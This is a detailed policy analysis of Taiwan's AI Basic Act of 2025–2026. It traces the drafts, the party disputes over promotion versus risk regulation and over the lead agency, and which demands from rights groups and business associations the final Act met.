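# Taiwan's AI Basic Act: the dispute between promoting industry and regulating by risk

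## What is the AI Basic Act, and why did the government put promotion first?

The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act (人工智慧基本法; "the Act") is Taiwan's first general statute on artificial intelligence. The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Its 20 articles define AI, set seven principles for government policy, provide for public support of the industry and direct ministries to write risk-based rules. Article 1 of the official text, 總統府's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), lists many purposes, starting with building a "smart nation" and developing AI research and the AI industry. A safe environment for using AI, digital equality and the protection of basic rights come later in the list.

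For more than a year before the vote, the cabinet, legislators, rights groups and companies argued over what sort of law Taiwan needed. Some wanted a law to promote AI, with the state funding research, opening up data and removing legal obstacles, while existing laws covered most harms. Others wanted a law that regulates by risk, placing heavier duties on those who build or use AI systems that could do more harm.

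Both models exist abroad. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with stricter rules at each higher level. *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨*, by the Taiwanese law professor 郭, lists the levels as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Japan's 2025 law is closer to the promotion model. The Japanese Cabinet Office's (内閣府) summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, describes a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and a national AI plan, which would add to existing criminal law and industry statutes.

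### What a basic law does

Taiwan has several basic laws (基本法), each of which sets principles and duties for the government in one field and leaves the detailed rules to other laws. *NSTC announced the draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, by the lawyers Tseng and Huang, compares the AI draft with the basic laws on road traffic safety and on science and technology, and observes that the draft placed no specific regulatory requirements on AI.

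Taiwan's AI Basic Act binds the government but not private companies or individuals, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (章, 2026), a study of the Act and intellectual property by the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin. Because the Act contains no penalties of its own, Chang classes it as soft law, in contrast to the EU and South Korean statutes.

The word "basic" does not give such a law a higher rank either. Under Article 16 of the statute that governs Taiwan's legislation (中央法規標準法), a special law on a subject prevails over a general one, and 章 finds nothing there that lets a basic law override a special law. A policy in the Act takes full effect only once parliament or a ministry has put it into an operative law or regulation. For example, the health ministry will need authority under health legislation if it wants to make hospitals test a diagnostic system before using it. 章 considers the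 Act's most serious defect to be its failure to define the rights people hold when others develop or use AI, rather than its lack of penalties.

Party politics also shaped the text. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, writes the government's bills. The president appoints its head, the premier, without a vote in parliament, so the cabinet and the parliamentary majority can belong to opposing camps. Throughout this debate, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) governed while the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and Taiwan People's Party (TPP) together held a majority in the Legislative Yuan. The cabinet could therefore propose an AI law but could not settle its final wording alone. In May 2024, for example, the legislature passed a set of amendments despite opposition from 51 DPP legislators, according to the DPP caucus's petition to the Constitutional Court (柯, *法規範憲法審査聲請書*).

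Legislators had taken up the subject years earlier. The consultation dates in the timeline below come from Digital Policy Alert's *National Science and Technology Council opened consultation on basic law*, and the other dates come from 章.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Jason Hsu (許毓仁) and 20 other legislators propose an AI development basic law |
| September 2022 | The TPP caucus proposes an AI development law |
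| 15 July 2024 | The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) publishes its draft and takes comments until 13 September |
| 22 October 2024 | The NSTC submits the draft to the Executive Yuan |
| 26 February 2025 | The Executive Yuan hands the draft to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) |
| 28 August 2025 | The Executive Yuan approves its own draft and sends it to parliament |
| 23 December 2025 | The Legislative Yuan passes the Act |
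| 14 January 2026 | The president promulgates the Act, and it takes effect |

### The NSTC draft of July 2024

The draft from the NSTC, the cabinet-level body for research policy, had 18 articles. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rolls out draft artificial intelligence law* (2024) called the text "generally vague". Article 2 defined AI as a machine-based system that can operate autonomously and uses machine learning and algorithms to turn input into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3 set out seven principles for the government to follow. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024) identifies the foreign models from which the drafters borrowed each principle.

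| Principle | What it covered | Foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development and well-being | Social fairness, the environment, training to narrow the digital divide | Hiroshima Process code of conduct |
| Human autonomy | Basic rights, cultural values, human supervision | OECD Recommendation on AI |
| Privacy and data governance | Minimal use of personal data, reuse of non-sensitive data | US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
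| Security and safety | Robust systems, protection against attacks | US Blueprint; Singapore's proposed framework for generative AI |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure or labelling of AI output | EU ethics guidelines of 2019 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | As little algorithmic bias as possible | US Blueprint |
| Accountability | Responsibility inside organisations and towards society | Singapore's proposed framework |

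In *人工智慧倫理規範的立法*, the legal scholar Wang Chi-hsuan (王) found little difference between these principles and those of other major countries. All five foreign documents, though, are guidance or voluntary codes. The EU's AI Act offered a binding model. The EU had published it on 12 July 2024, three days before the NSTC released its draft, according to *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025), a report by the NSTC official Wang Kai-ping on a conference visit to Amsterdam.

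Much of the rest of the draft concerned support for the industry. The government was to plan resources for AI and offer companies subsidies, commissions, investment, and tax or financing incentives. It was also to cooperate with private firms, join international research programmes and teach AI in schools, in workplaces and to the public. Sector regulators, the ministries and agencies that already oversee fields such as health or finance, could set up test environments where companies could try out new AI products under supervision. The data articles also supported the industry by requiring the government to open, share and reuse more data and to improve the quality and quantity of training data, while respecting intellectual property and Taiwan's cultural diversity. The personal data authority was to help regulators build privacy protection into systems from the design stage.

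Article 5 required officials to interpret other laws in line with the seven principles and in a way that did not hinder new technologies and services. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights objected to this clause in *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*.

The draft's language on risk was weaker. As Tseng and Huang render it, the central provision required MODA to promote a risk classification framework in line with international standards, so that sector regulators "may" write risk rules for their own industries, though none had to. A separate article required the government to prevent AI applications from injuring people, damaging property, disturbing social order, discriminating or spreading false information, where these breached existing rules. MODA and other agencies could supply testing tools for this purpose. The draft's firmest duty on risk applied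 to the government's own use of AI. Whenever the government used AI in its operations or services, it had to assess the risks and plan its response, and agencies had to adopt rules of use or internal controls.

Under the draft, the government was also to set conditions for using AI and rules on responsibility, remedies, compensation and insurance, based on the risk classification. It was to do this with tools such as labelling, testing and traceability. According to TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024), these rules were to cover foreign AI products.

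The accountability rules exempted activities before an AI system's application, so as not to restrict academic and industrial research, K&L Gates explains. Those activities had to meet only the core principles. A university group training a model to read X-rays, for example, would not have been subject to the new liability rules until somebody put the model to use. Trials were a difficult case because a company testing an unfinished driving system on public roads has not yet launched a product but can already hurt someone.

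Finally, every government authority was to review its duties and laws against the new principles. Tseng and Huang report no deadline for these reviews. In the meantime, where no rule existed, sector regulators would interpret the basic law together with the NSTC.

### What the cabinet changed

The Executive Yuan draft of August 2025 had 17 articles, and the last let the cabinet decide when the law would take effect, according to Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released*. The law firm K&L Gates considered the draft a slightly revised version of the NSTC text, but most of the revisions concerned risk.

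K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) describes the main changes the cabinet made to the NSTC's draft. The cabinet added national security to the interests that AI must not damage. It also went beyond prevention by providing for harmful applications to be restricted or prohibited. K&L Gates reads this as an order to MODA to write the bans itself, but that is doubtful. According to the article-by-article summary in TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), MODA creates the risk classification framework and the sector regulators write the rules. The wording on regulators also became slightly firmer. The NSTC had written that they "may" use the framework to set graded rules. Under Article 9, in TIPLO's wording, they "should, as needed" do so, which still lets a regulator do nothing if it sees no need.

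Article 11 limited the government's duty to settle liability, compensation and insurance to high-risk applications, a narrower field than the NSTC draft had covered. It still exempted research before application from liability rules, but no longer exempted testing in real-world conditions or using research results to provide a product or service. This was a real concession to the case for regulation, since outsiders can come to harm at these stages. The change would have practical effect only once a ministry had written the liability rules.

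TIPLO's list of the cabinet's articles does not include the Article 5 instruction not to hinder new technology, so the cabinet seems to have dropped it as a separate provision. The Act as passed includes a stronger version, the priority clause, which came from legislators' bills.

### The executive's reasons

Ministers presented the law as a balance in which growth came first. Before the NSTC draft appeared, the council's minister, Wu Cheng-wen (吳誠文), said it would cover industrial development, innovation and human rights, according to the trade site BlockTempo. The cabinet approved its version a year later. TIPLO reported that its stated aims were to encourage innovation, keep pace with international standards and make Taiwan an "AI island", while also attending to personal data and intellectual property. After the vote, the Ministry of Digital Affairs wrote of balancing development and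 security in *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. It listed as priorities a generous AI budget, subsidies, room for experiments, talent, infrastructure and data.

The cabinet's explanatory notes to the seven principles give more space to protection. In the notes on accountability, which 章 quotes, the cabinet expects developers, deployers and end users each to carry responsibility over the life of a system. The articles themselves placed no duty on any of them. To defend this gap, the executive had to show that the protection would come from elsewhere.

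One candidate was existing law. MODA made this argument most clearly after the Act had passed, in a human rights assessment that parliament had ordered by resolution (數位發展部, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*). The ministry wrote that the constitution, the Personal Data Protection Act and the Employment Service Act continue to apply within their scope, and that the arrival of AI leaves no "legal vacuum". This is right as far as it goes. An employer who unlawfully rejects applicants cannot avoid liability by blaming the software that ranked them. The NSTC's article on harm also fits the argument, because it was aimed at conduct that already broke some rule.

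But both drafts implied that existing laws had gaps. Each included a procedure for matters that no law covered, and each called for new rules on liability, remedies and insurance. The NSTC draft also relied on existing laws to address harms, even though its Article 5 directed officials to interpret those same laws in ways that did not hinder new technology.

The executive also held that detailed duties belong in sector legislation. In its October 2025 written report to parliament (數位發展部, 2025), issued in the name of minister Lin Yi-jing (林宜敬), MODA promised to seek the parties' support for the bill in keeping with the structure of a basic law. The NSTC official 王 expected sector regulators to define specific duties for high-risk applications as needed. There is a good case for this, since errors in loan decisions and cancer diagnoses call for different tests, and the financial and health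 authorities know their fields better than a digital ministry does.

It depends, though, on regulators writing the rules. The NSTC draft did not require them to do so or set a deadline, and the cabinet let them decide whether rules were needed. According to 章, a cabinet meeting on digital law had listed several pieces of important work in progress: a bill to promote the use of data, an amendment defining AI products in the Industrial Innovation Act, a bill on national health insurance data, and criteria for deciding which agency governs which online matters. The list also included MODA's risk classification framework and a testing centre, both meant to help regulators identify and manage high-risk applications. None of the bills, as 章 describes them, set duties for the people who build or deploy such applications.

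The remaining argument was about cost. 王 advised sector regulators to offer guidance, tools and publicity before hard rules, so that companies could comply without a large rise in costs. The report is one official's recommendation, not a cabinet decision, and it does not emphasize the size of Taiwan's market. It does show that in Europe the NSTC could see fines of up to 7% of a company's annual turnover and an exhibition hall full of vendors selling compliance software.

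王 cites the EU as an example of issuing guidance before binding rules, but according to the dates in the same report, the EU passed its statute first and published its guidelines on prohibited uses on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect. European companies did get draft guidance on reporting serious incidents well ahead of the duty to report them, but by then they knew that the duty was coming and when. Neither of the executive's drafts gave Taiwanese companies such a date. Because a basic law binds only the government, neither draft would have imposed compliance costs on them until a regulator acted. The worry about cost was a reason to write sector rules carefully, but it did not explain why the drafts set no deadline for writing them.

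## What did legislators want instead, and which agency should lead?

Legislators submitted as many as 14 alternative versions of the law, according to Chuang and Kuo's article in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*. The versions that most changed the final text came from the KMT. The parties were closer on whether to promote or regulate AI than their rivalry might suggest. They clashed more openly over whether the Act should name a lead agency, and which one.

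### The rival bills

Chang (章) lists six bills, all led by KMT legislators, that named the NSTC as lead authority, and quotes provisions from several other bills. Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞), the law's leading sponsor, described his own bill to a committee in May 2025. His speech is in the parliament's video record, 立法院's *第11屆第3會期教育及文化、交通委員會第1次聯席會議* (2025).

| Lead sponsor | Party | Lead authority | Main provisions on promotion and protection |
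|---|---|---|---|
| Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞), 37 signatories | KMT | NSTC, plus a special committee under the premier | Subsidies, shared training data, priority for new technology where rules conflict; basic rights as the leading aim |
| Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄), 20 signatories | KMT | NSTC, plus a special committee | The same subsidies and support, with the lead authority writing the rules for them |
| Wan Mei-ling (萬美玲), 18 signatories | KMT | NSTC | A principle that AI must not infringe intellectual property |
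| Fan Yun (范雲), 18 signatories | DPP | NSTC not named | Better training data, with attention to unpaid use of news content |
| TPP caucus | TPP | NSTC not named | Rewards for companies that share data; disclosure, explainability and traceability |

Ko's case for a law was largely industrial. After the final vote, he said that global AI would be unattainable without Taiwan's chips and engineers, and called for clearer rules on autonomous driving, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025). In his May speech, he said the state should build a store of training data. He said OpenAI spends at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on content, and cited a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that training a model could cost US$100 billion by 2027. Research institutes, non-profits and start-ups could not pay such sums.

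Wan's bill took the opposite position on data, citing a 2023 letter in which Taiwan's intellectual property office said that training a model on large numbers of works involves copying them and needs the owners' permission. Fan Yun raised a similar concern about copyright in the notes to her bill, citing complaints from publishers abroad and the copyright duties in the EU's AI Act. Ko and other legislators accepted Wan's principle in a later amendment, but parliament left it out of the Act. 章 suspects that legislators feared it would hold AI back.

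The TPP caucus combined both aims. It wanted incentives for companies to put their data on a common platform, and it proposed that AI development should include disclosing relevant information and keeping it possible to hold someone accountable.

The parties therefore did not divide neatly into promoters and regulators. The KMT's bills differed on developers' obligations to copyright owners, and Ko's bill favoured new technology more strongly than the DPP cabinet's. This evidence mostly concerns data and copyright, the subject of Chang's study, and the parties may have been further apart on other issues, such as banning particular uses of AI.

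### Why the Act has no penalties

Chuang and Kuo also list penalties for AI developers or users among the controversies over the bills, but do not attribute the penalties to a particular party or sponsor. They record the objection that a basic law may be the wrong place for penalties, and a related worry that the Act would become hard to distinguish from the statutes meant to implement it.

This objection has some merit, because a law must set out a company's duties before it can fine the company, and a law addressed to the government does not set out such duties. Legislators who wanted penalties would have had to add duties for developers or users, which would have brought the Act much closer to the EU's.

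Opposition from the ministries cannot fully explain why penalties failed. The KMT and TPP overrode the cabinet on the lead authority and the special committee, and they had the votes to do the same on penalties. Most likely, the majority did not want penalties either, or at least not in this law.

The last sentence of Article 16 requires the authorities to restrict or prohibit AI uses that cause the harms listed in Article 5, but only "in accordance with laws and regulations". Any fine has to come from another statute. For example, 章 points out that a developer who infringes copyright already faces civil and criminal liability under copyright law.

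### How "do not hinder" became "give priority"

The priority clause began in Article 5 of the NSTC draft as a milder instruction not to hinder new technology. 章 traces the present clause to the bills by Ko and Hsu.

Article 13 of both bills required the state to provide "fair use", support and subsidies when developers build, train and test AI. Hsu's version then left the lead authority to write rules for these measures. Only Ko's covered conflicts between rules. In those cases, officials were to give priority to guaranteeing the supply of new technologies and services, provided the bill's basic principles were met, and other laws were to change if necessary.

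Article 11(1) of the Act keeps most of Ko's sentence in slightly softer words. In a conflict, it gives priority to "promoting the provision of new technologies and services", subject to the seven principles in Article 4. Parliament dropped the line about changing other laws, but Article 18 may have a similar effect because it gives the government two years to revise any rules that do not conform to the Act.

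Under the NSTC's wording, which tells officials not to hinder new technology, an official facing two conflicting rules could still choose the more protective one if it created no unnecessary obstacle. Ko's wording tells officials to give new technology priority, so they would have to start from the rule more favorable to it.

The Taiwan Association for Human Rights had objected even to the milder version. It feared that Article 5 of the NSTC draft would take precedence over the Personal Data Protection Act, financial supervision and the rules on medical devices, and that officials would then lose existing legal tools for keeping AI's data sources and applications safe.

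Chang dislikes the clause too, but doubts that it has such power. Special laws prevail over a basic law even when the basic law is newer, so the data protection law would still take precedence over the Act. 章 also argues that the government cannot "provide" fair use, because parliament writes the exceptions to copyright and courts apply them to individual cases. A ministry could at most draft an amendment.

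Chang considers whether Article 11(1) would let the National Central Library copy university theses into the training data of a language model. A special statute requires the library to make theses available to readers on its premises, even if an author objects to publication. He would rather believe that Article 11(1) does not allow the copying, because it would not satisfy the principles in Article 4.

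That answer depends on how officials and courts read the principles, which are broad. The rule about special laws also leaves some cases open. Suppose a hospital wants to share patient records with the names removed, and the data protection law could reasonably be read to allow or forbid it. Both readings are consistent with that law, and Article 11(1) favours the one that allows the sharing. The privacy principle in Article 4 still counts against sharing, but an official who thinks the safeguards are adequate could consider it satisfied.

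The Act's opening article also gives the broader reading some support. It leaves matters that the Act does not cover to other laws, and a ministry could argue that Article 11(1) does cover conflicts between rules. Chang's reading is stronger, because Article 11(1) does not state that it overrides the usual order of precedence between special and general laws. TAHR's fear that the clause would displace existing laws wholesale therefore looks overstated, but the clause could still weaken protection where those laws are vague.

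The priority clause could also affect laws that parliament has yet to pass. As 章 notes, MODA's draft statute on data use defines government data to include material that agencies have obtained from others. This could include works to which others hold the copyright. If agencies read the statute together with the priority clause, they might open those works to AI developers without asking the owners.

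### The fight over the lead authority

The NSTC announced in November 2023 that it planned an AI basic law, but it did not want the law to name an agency in charge. By March 2025 it no longer controlled the draft, but it was still saying that the law would not designate one, according to Chuang and Ke in *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?*

The Executive Yuan had moved the draft to MODA on 26 February. It reasoned that AI affects national security, that managing high-risk AI affects people's rights, and that MODA already handled risk management and data governance. 章 adds that MODA would also interpret the articles later. The cabinet had therefore chosen an agency to look after the law in practice, although its draft followed the usual form of a basic law and named none.

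While the cabinet reviewed the text, Ko pressed then MODA minister Huang Yen-nan (黃彥男) to speed it up, arguing that the government's ten new AI infrastructure projects needed the basic law as their parent statute. Huang replied that the ministry had revised some articles in two meetings and that the draft was in legal review, according to 吳, a reporter for the financial news site 鉅亨網.

Parliament took up KMT legislators' bills three and a half months before the cabinet's own bill arrived. On 16 April 2025 Ko, a convener of the Education and Culture Committee that session, held what he called the legislature's first public hearing on an AI basic law. On 14 May his committee met jointly with the Transportation Committee to consider seven bills, all led by KMT legislators. According to the Legislative Yuan (立法院), the agenda allowed only questions and answers, with no clause-by-clause review.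 Four of the seven, led by Ko, Hsu, Wan and Chiu Jo-hua (邱若華), were among the six bills that named the NSTC. Hsieh Yi-feng (謝衣鳯) and Lin Szu-ming (林思銘) led the other two of those six.

DPP legislators objected that basic laws traditionally name no lead authority. That argument rests only on custom. A better one, raised in a dispute that Chuang and Kuo record, is that naming an authority early could limit the government's flexibility. AI policy touches many fields, including health, finance and employment, and the cabinet had already changed its mind once about who should handle the draft. The cabinet also wanted each regulator to write rules for its own field, as MODA's deputy minister, Isabel Hou (侯宜秀), repeated in remarks reported by Taiwan News. This would leave a single lead authority with less to do.

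However, more than a year passed between the NSTC's draft and the cabinet's bill, and this delay was good evidence for the opposition. When no agency is responsible for a law, legislators have nobody in particular to question if the work stalls. Ko also wanted to bring together AI work spread across several ministries. He gave this as a reason for the special committee, but it also supports naming a lead authority.

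The reason for making the NSTC that authority seems less clear. A research council suits a law meant to promote research and industry, but the digital ministry (MODA) was responsible for the work on risk and data. A legislator who cared most about controlling high-risk applications would have had good reason to choose MODA.

In committee, MODA and the NSTC advised against some provisions. Opposition legislators held the disputed clauses over for negotiation in the full chamber, where their majority passed them, as Chuang and Kuo describe. On 23 December 2025, the KMT and TPP adopted the clause naming the NSTC as lead agency over the DPP's objections, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025).

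### Who does what under the Act

The vote named the NSTC lead authority but left most of the work on risk to other agencies. The Presidential Office's official text divides the main tasks as follows.

| Body | Tasks | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| NSTC | Acts as central lead authority, runs the special committee's secretariat, advises regulators on gaps in existing rules | 2, 6, 18 |
| MODA | Promotes the risk classification framework, helps regulators write rules, provides or recommends testing tools | 5, 16 |
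| Sector regulators | Handle matters within their fields, write risk-based rules, identify high-risk applications in consultation with MODA | 2, 5, 16 |
| National AI Strategy Special Committee | Coordinates and supervises AI affairs nationwide, draws up the national AI development outline | 6 |

City and county governments are the lead authorities at local level.

Right after the vote, Chuang and Kuo wondered whether MODA or the NSTC would manage the subordinate rules. On risk, the Act points to MODA and the sector regulators, and this is what has happened in practice. In its April report to parliament, *業務概況報告* (2026), MODA (數位發展部) said it planned to send the risk classification framework to the Executive Yuan for approval. It issued the finished framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), on 7 July. Parliament relied on MODA as well. The resolution behind the ministry's human rights assessment also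 asked it to assess AI's effects on children and gender, together with the NSTC and other ministries.

The NSTC gained one real power over how the Act is interpreted. The cabinet had meant MODA to interpret the law. Under Article 18, however, a sector regulator must consult the NSTC, as lead authority, when existing rules do not cover a matter. The consultation settles how to interpret and apply the Act until new rules are made. For example, if the transport ministry found no rule for an AI system that controls traffic, it would have to consult the NSTC. Article 18 would not require it to consult MODA, even if MODA knew more about the system's risks.

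### The premier's special committee

The Executive Yuan also opposed the National AI Strategy Special Committee proposed in the bills by Ko and Hsu. In a written report for the May 2025 session, quoted by 章, it argued that existing cross-ministry arrangements or task forces could handle major AI events and emergencies, and that it could also raise them at its existing meetings on digital policy and law.

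Those meetings already covered many of the new committee's subjects. Three ministers without portfolio jointly chaired them, with separate groups for AI law, personal data, data innovation and digital services. The critics whom Chuang and Kuo cite also warned of duplication. Chang expects the committee to take over some of the meetings' functions, which would reduce the overlap.

The Act gives the committee more weight than meetings the cabinet called as needed. The premier convenes it, and its members include scholars, civil groups, industry representatives, ministers and local government heads. It must meet at least once a year, and also when an emergency or major event occurs. Its main task is to draw up and review the national AI development outline.

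Premier Cho Jung-tai (卓榮泰) chaired the first meeting of the National AI Strategy Special Committee on 23 June 2026, a little over five months after the Act took effect. The meeting settled on a vision of "sovereign AI", which would use local data and reflect Taiwan's democratic values, and chose education, medicine, finance and justice as the areas to demonstrate it in, according to the Central News Agency's *卓榮泰定調主權AI* (2026). Cho wanted Taiwan, known for its manufacturing strength, to become a model for using AI well, as 三立新聞網's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議* (2026) reported.

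Two members, the KMT mayors Chiang Wan-an (蔣萬安) of Taipei and Lu Shiow-yen (盧秀燕) of Taichung, did not attend the committee's first meeting, according to NOWnews' *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議* (2026). One missed meeting is weak evidence of whether the committee can work across party lines, though their party had pressed for its creation. The government does not appear to have announced a second meeting or the adoption of the development outline by early December 2026.

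## What did rights groups and companies ask for?

Rights groups and business associations both complained that the NSTC's 2024 draft was vague and feared that vague rules would make companies hesitate. But the rights groups asked parliament to write rights, bans or sanctions into the law, while most of the business associations preferred broad principles and as few new rules as possible.

### Enforceable rights and listed bans

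The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese group that campaigns on the courts and the rule of law, welcomed the decision to legislate but considered the draft a hollow policy statement. Its main objection was that the draft gave people no rights they could assert.

The executive had argued that detailed duties do not belong in a basic law. The foundation answered by citing other Taiwanese basic laws that grant rights. The basic law on education recognises students' rights to learn and to physical autonomy, and requires the government to provide effective and fair relief when someone infringes them. The basic law on indigenous peoples protects their rights to land and natural resources. These examples show that parliament could include individual rights in a basic law.

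The foundation returned to the subject while the parties were negotiating the final text. In Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?*, it set out six rights as a minimum:

- to be informed
- to have automated decisions explained
- to opt out of automated decision-making
- to equality
- to an effective remedy
- to take part in making policy

The opt-out would probably cost the most to provide, because a bank that uses software to reject loan applications would have to keep staff who could decide the same cases without it.

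Both texts also called for clear prohibitions. In 2024 the Judicial Reform Foundation suggested starting from the EU's banned uses, such as social scoring, and adapting them to Taiwan.

The foundation also complained that the draft named no competent authority and set no deadline for reviewing existing laws. The basic laws on communications, the ocean and indigenous peoples give the government two or three years. The foundation compared the draft's approach to subsidising people to drive before writing the traffic rules. It also counted 68 defined terms in the EU's AI Act and only one in the draft. It warned that without definitions of research and application, a company could escape liability by claiming that its product was still in testing. The cabinet later removed real-world testing from the exemption, which partly closed this gap.

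The foundation also doubted that a basic law could authorise ministries to issue binding risk rules, and Chang's later analysis supports that doubt.

### The state's own use of AI

The Taiwan Association for Human Rights (TAHR) was more concerned with the government as a user of AI. It cited three projects:

- The Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, had caused controversy by using generative AI to draft rulings in criminal cases.
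- The Ministry of Justice had an AI tool for assessing whether offenders would reoffend, and TAHR considered it opaque.
- The National Health Insurance Administration had announced a project with Google to assess people's risk of diabetes. TAHR questioned where the training data came from, because parliament had not yet passed the bill meant to govern the use of health insurance data.

People cannot easily avoid AI used by the government. A defendant who distrusts a court's software cannot switch to another court system the way a customer can switch banks. TAHR therefore asked for procedures that agencies must follow when they develop and use AI, along with accountability, remedies and assessments of AI's effect on basic rights. In the short term, it wanted agencies to review the AI and automated algorithms they already had.

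The draft required agencies to assess the risks of their own AI, so TAHR went too far in suggesting that the draft set no procedural requirements for agencies. But an agency could have met that duty with an internal document that it never showed to defendants or patients.

The health project was still causing concern in December 2025, when Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission (國家人權委員會) published an opinion paper on AI, *臺灣人工智慧發展的人權治理意見書*. The commission belongs to the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials, and its advice is not binding. Civil groups had told it that agencies often announce AI projects only when they are nearly finished or already in use. The groups could not find out whether the Google project used health insurance data or whether patients had consented.

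### Rights or risk levels?

Unlike some other critics, the international digital rights organisation Access Now opposed copying the EU's risk levels. Its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024) said that people's rights are non-negotiable and do not depend on how risky a system is, and that sorting systems by risk encourages the belief that safeguards can make any of them acceptable. Access Now named remote biometric identification, automated gender "detection" and the prediction of behaviour as uses that no safeguard could make acceptable.

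The objection is strong against a scheme with no bans, where even the worst use of AI only leads to more paperwork. It is weaker if the scheme prohibits some uses, as the EU's does, and the remaining dispute would then be over which uses to prohibit.

Access Now was also willing to work with the draft, and supported its seven principles, the link with data protection and the duty on agencies to assess their own AI. It suggested that MODA's framework include risks to human rights in its definition of risk, and that the law ban any system whose risks could not be sufficiently reduced. It also asked for sanctions and for public registers of AI systems, covering at least those that public authorities use. A register would have helped with TAHR's complaint, because outsiders could have looked up the reoffending tool and seen what data it used.

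### What business associations wanted

The business positions described here come from foreign chambers of commerce, a financial association and a US technology association. They don't show what Taiwan's chip and server makers or its own AI companies wanted, and those firms may have had different interests. For example, a server maker sells equipment to AI developers, while a bank is responsible for the loan applications its software rejects. The Asia Internet Coalition, a group of internet companies, also filed comments on the draft.

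In *Approaching Smarter AI Regulations* (2024), the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan (AmCham) criticised the draft act's definition of AI. It said companies could not tell which rules would apply to them, especially if they used AI without developing it, and that uncertainty about compliance and "potential penalties" might discourage investment. The draft contained no penalties, so this concern was about the rules that would follow. AmCham asked for a flexible framework based on principles and risk, with the NSTC coordinating regulation, and for public hearings before the draft went to the cabinet.

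High-level guidelines that change with the technology allow flexibility, but a company that wants to know exactly what it must do needs fairly specific rules. The definitions and deadlines that the Judicial Reform Foundation demanded would have given companies more certainty but less freedom.

**High-risk labels.** ASIFMA (2024), an association of more than 160 banks, asset managers and other financial firms in Asia, proposed that the NSTC set out the factors that make a use high-risk and let each business rate its own uses, rather than have officials fix a classification standard. It argued that any official list would go out of date as the technology changed. That is a fair point about lists, but it does not explain why the company should make the final decision. A bank that rates its own credit model as low-risk saves itself work, and the applicants it rejects have no way to challenge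 the rating.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade group, largely supported the draft because it was flexible and matched international frameworks. The group asked for changes to the definitions related to harm and risk, and for rules that would not conflict with sector regulation or trade obligations (CCIA, 2024).

**Liability and human oversight.** ASIFMA wanted the law to divide responsibility among the parties, and in particular to distinguish developers from deployers. Under that approach, the developer of a fraud detector would not automatically be liable if a bank bought it and set it to block too many accounts. ASIFMA also opposed a blanket requirement to keep a human in every decision, because it expected that some systems would eventually work better without one. That position conflicts directly with the opt-out that the Judicial Reform Foundation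 later proposed.

AmCham Taiwan, a business group, also wanted the law to place some responsibility on companies that use AI, which the executive's drafts avoided. It said the draft concentrated on development and neglected use. That criticism doesn't fit the text well, since the draft placed no duties on developers either.

ASIFMA argued that AI should not face stricter data rules than the Personal Data Protection Act already imposed. It wanted the government to promote the reuse of data beyond the "non-sensitive" category. It also wanted data minimisation to apply only "where appropriate", because a firm may need extra personal data to test whether a model treats groups fairly.

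The European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan was closer to the rights groups. According to Focus Taiwan, the chamber called for comprehensive AI legislation in November 2025 and said Taiwan still lacked "human-centered" rules. It wanted safeguards against unilateral adverse decisions about employees, and warned that creators' rights would stay vulnerable unless Taiwan amended its Copyright Act.

### Which demands did the Act meet?

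| Demand | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A named lead authority | Judicial Reform Foundation; AmCham Taiwan wanted the NSTC to coordinate | Met: the NSTC (Article 2) |
| A deadline for reviewing existing rules | Judicial Reform Foundation | Met: two years (Article 18) |
| A framework in line with international standards | ASIFMA | Met (Article 16) |
| Rules for the government's own AI | TAHR | Partly met: agencies must assess risks |
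| Remedies for people whom AI harms | Judicial Reform Foundation, TAHR | Partly met: left to later rules on high-risk applications |
| Enforceable individual rights | Judicial Reform Foundation | Refused |
| Prohibited uses written into the law | Judicial Reform Foundation, Access Now | Refused: authorities can ban harmful uses only under other laws (Article 16) |
| Sanctions | Access Now | Refused |
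| A clearer definition of AI | Judicial Reform Foundation, AmCham Taiwan | Refused: almost unchanged (Article 3) |
| Companies rate their own risks | ASIFMA | Refused: sector regulators identify high-risk applications |
| Duties for companies that use AI | AmCham Taiwan | Refused: the Act binds only the government |

Parliament accepted demands about how the government should organise its work, but rejected those that would have given individuals a legal claim or placed a duty on companies. Lobbying may not explain why Parliament accepted the demands it did. For example, KMT legislators had their own reasons for naming the NSTC, and the draft included international alignment from the start.

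The definition of AI could limit what the Act covers. The official text still requires a system to work through "machine learning and algorithms" without explaining either term. ASIFMA had recommended the OECD's definition, which does not mention machine learning. On a literal reading of Article 3, a welfare agency that ranks applicants with a formula its staff wrote by hand is not using AI, so the Act's duties would not apply. TAHR had wanted agencies to review automated algorithms as well as AI.

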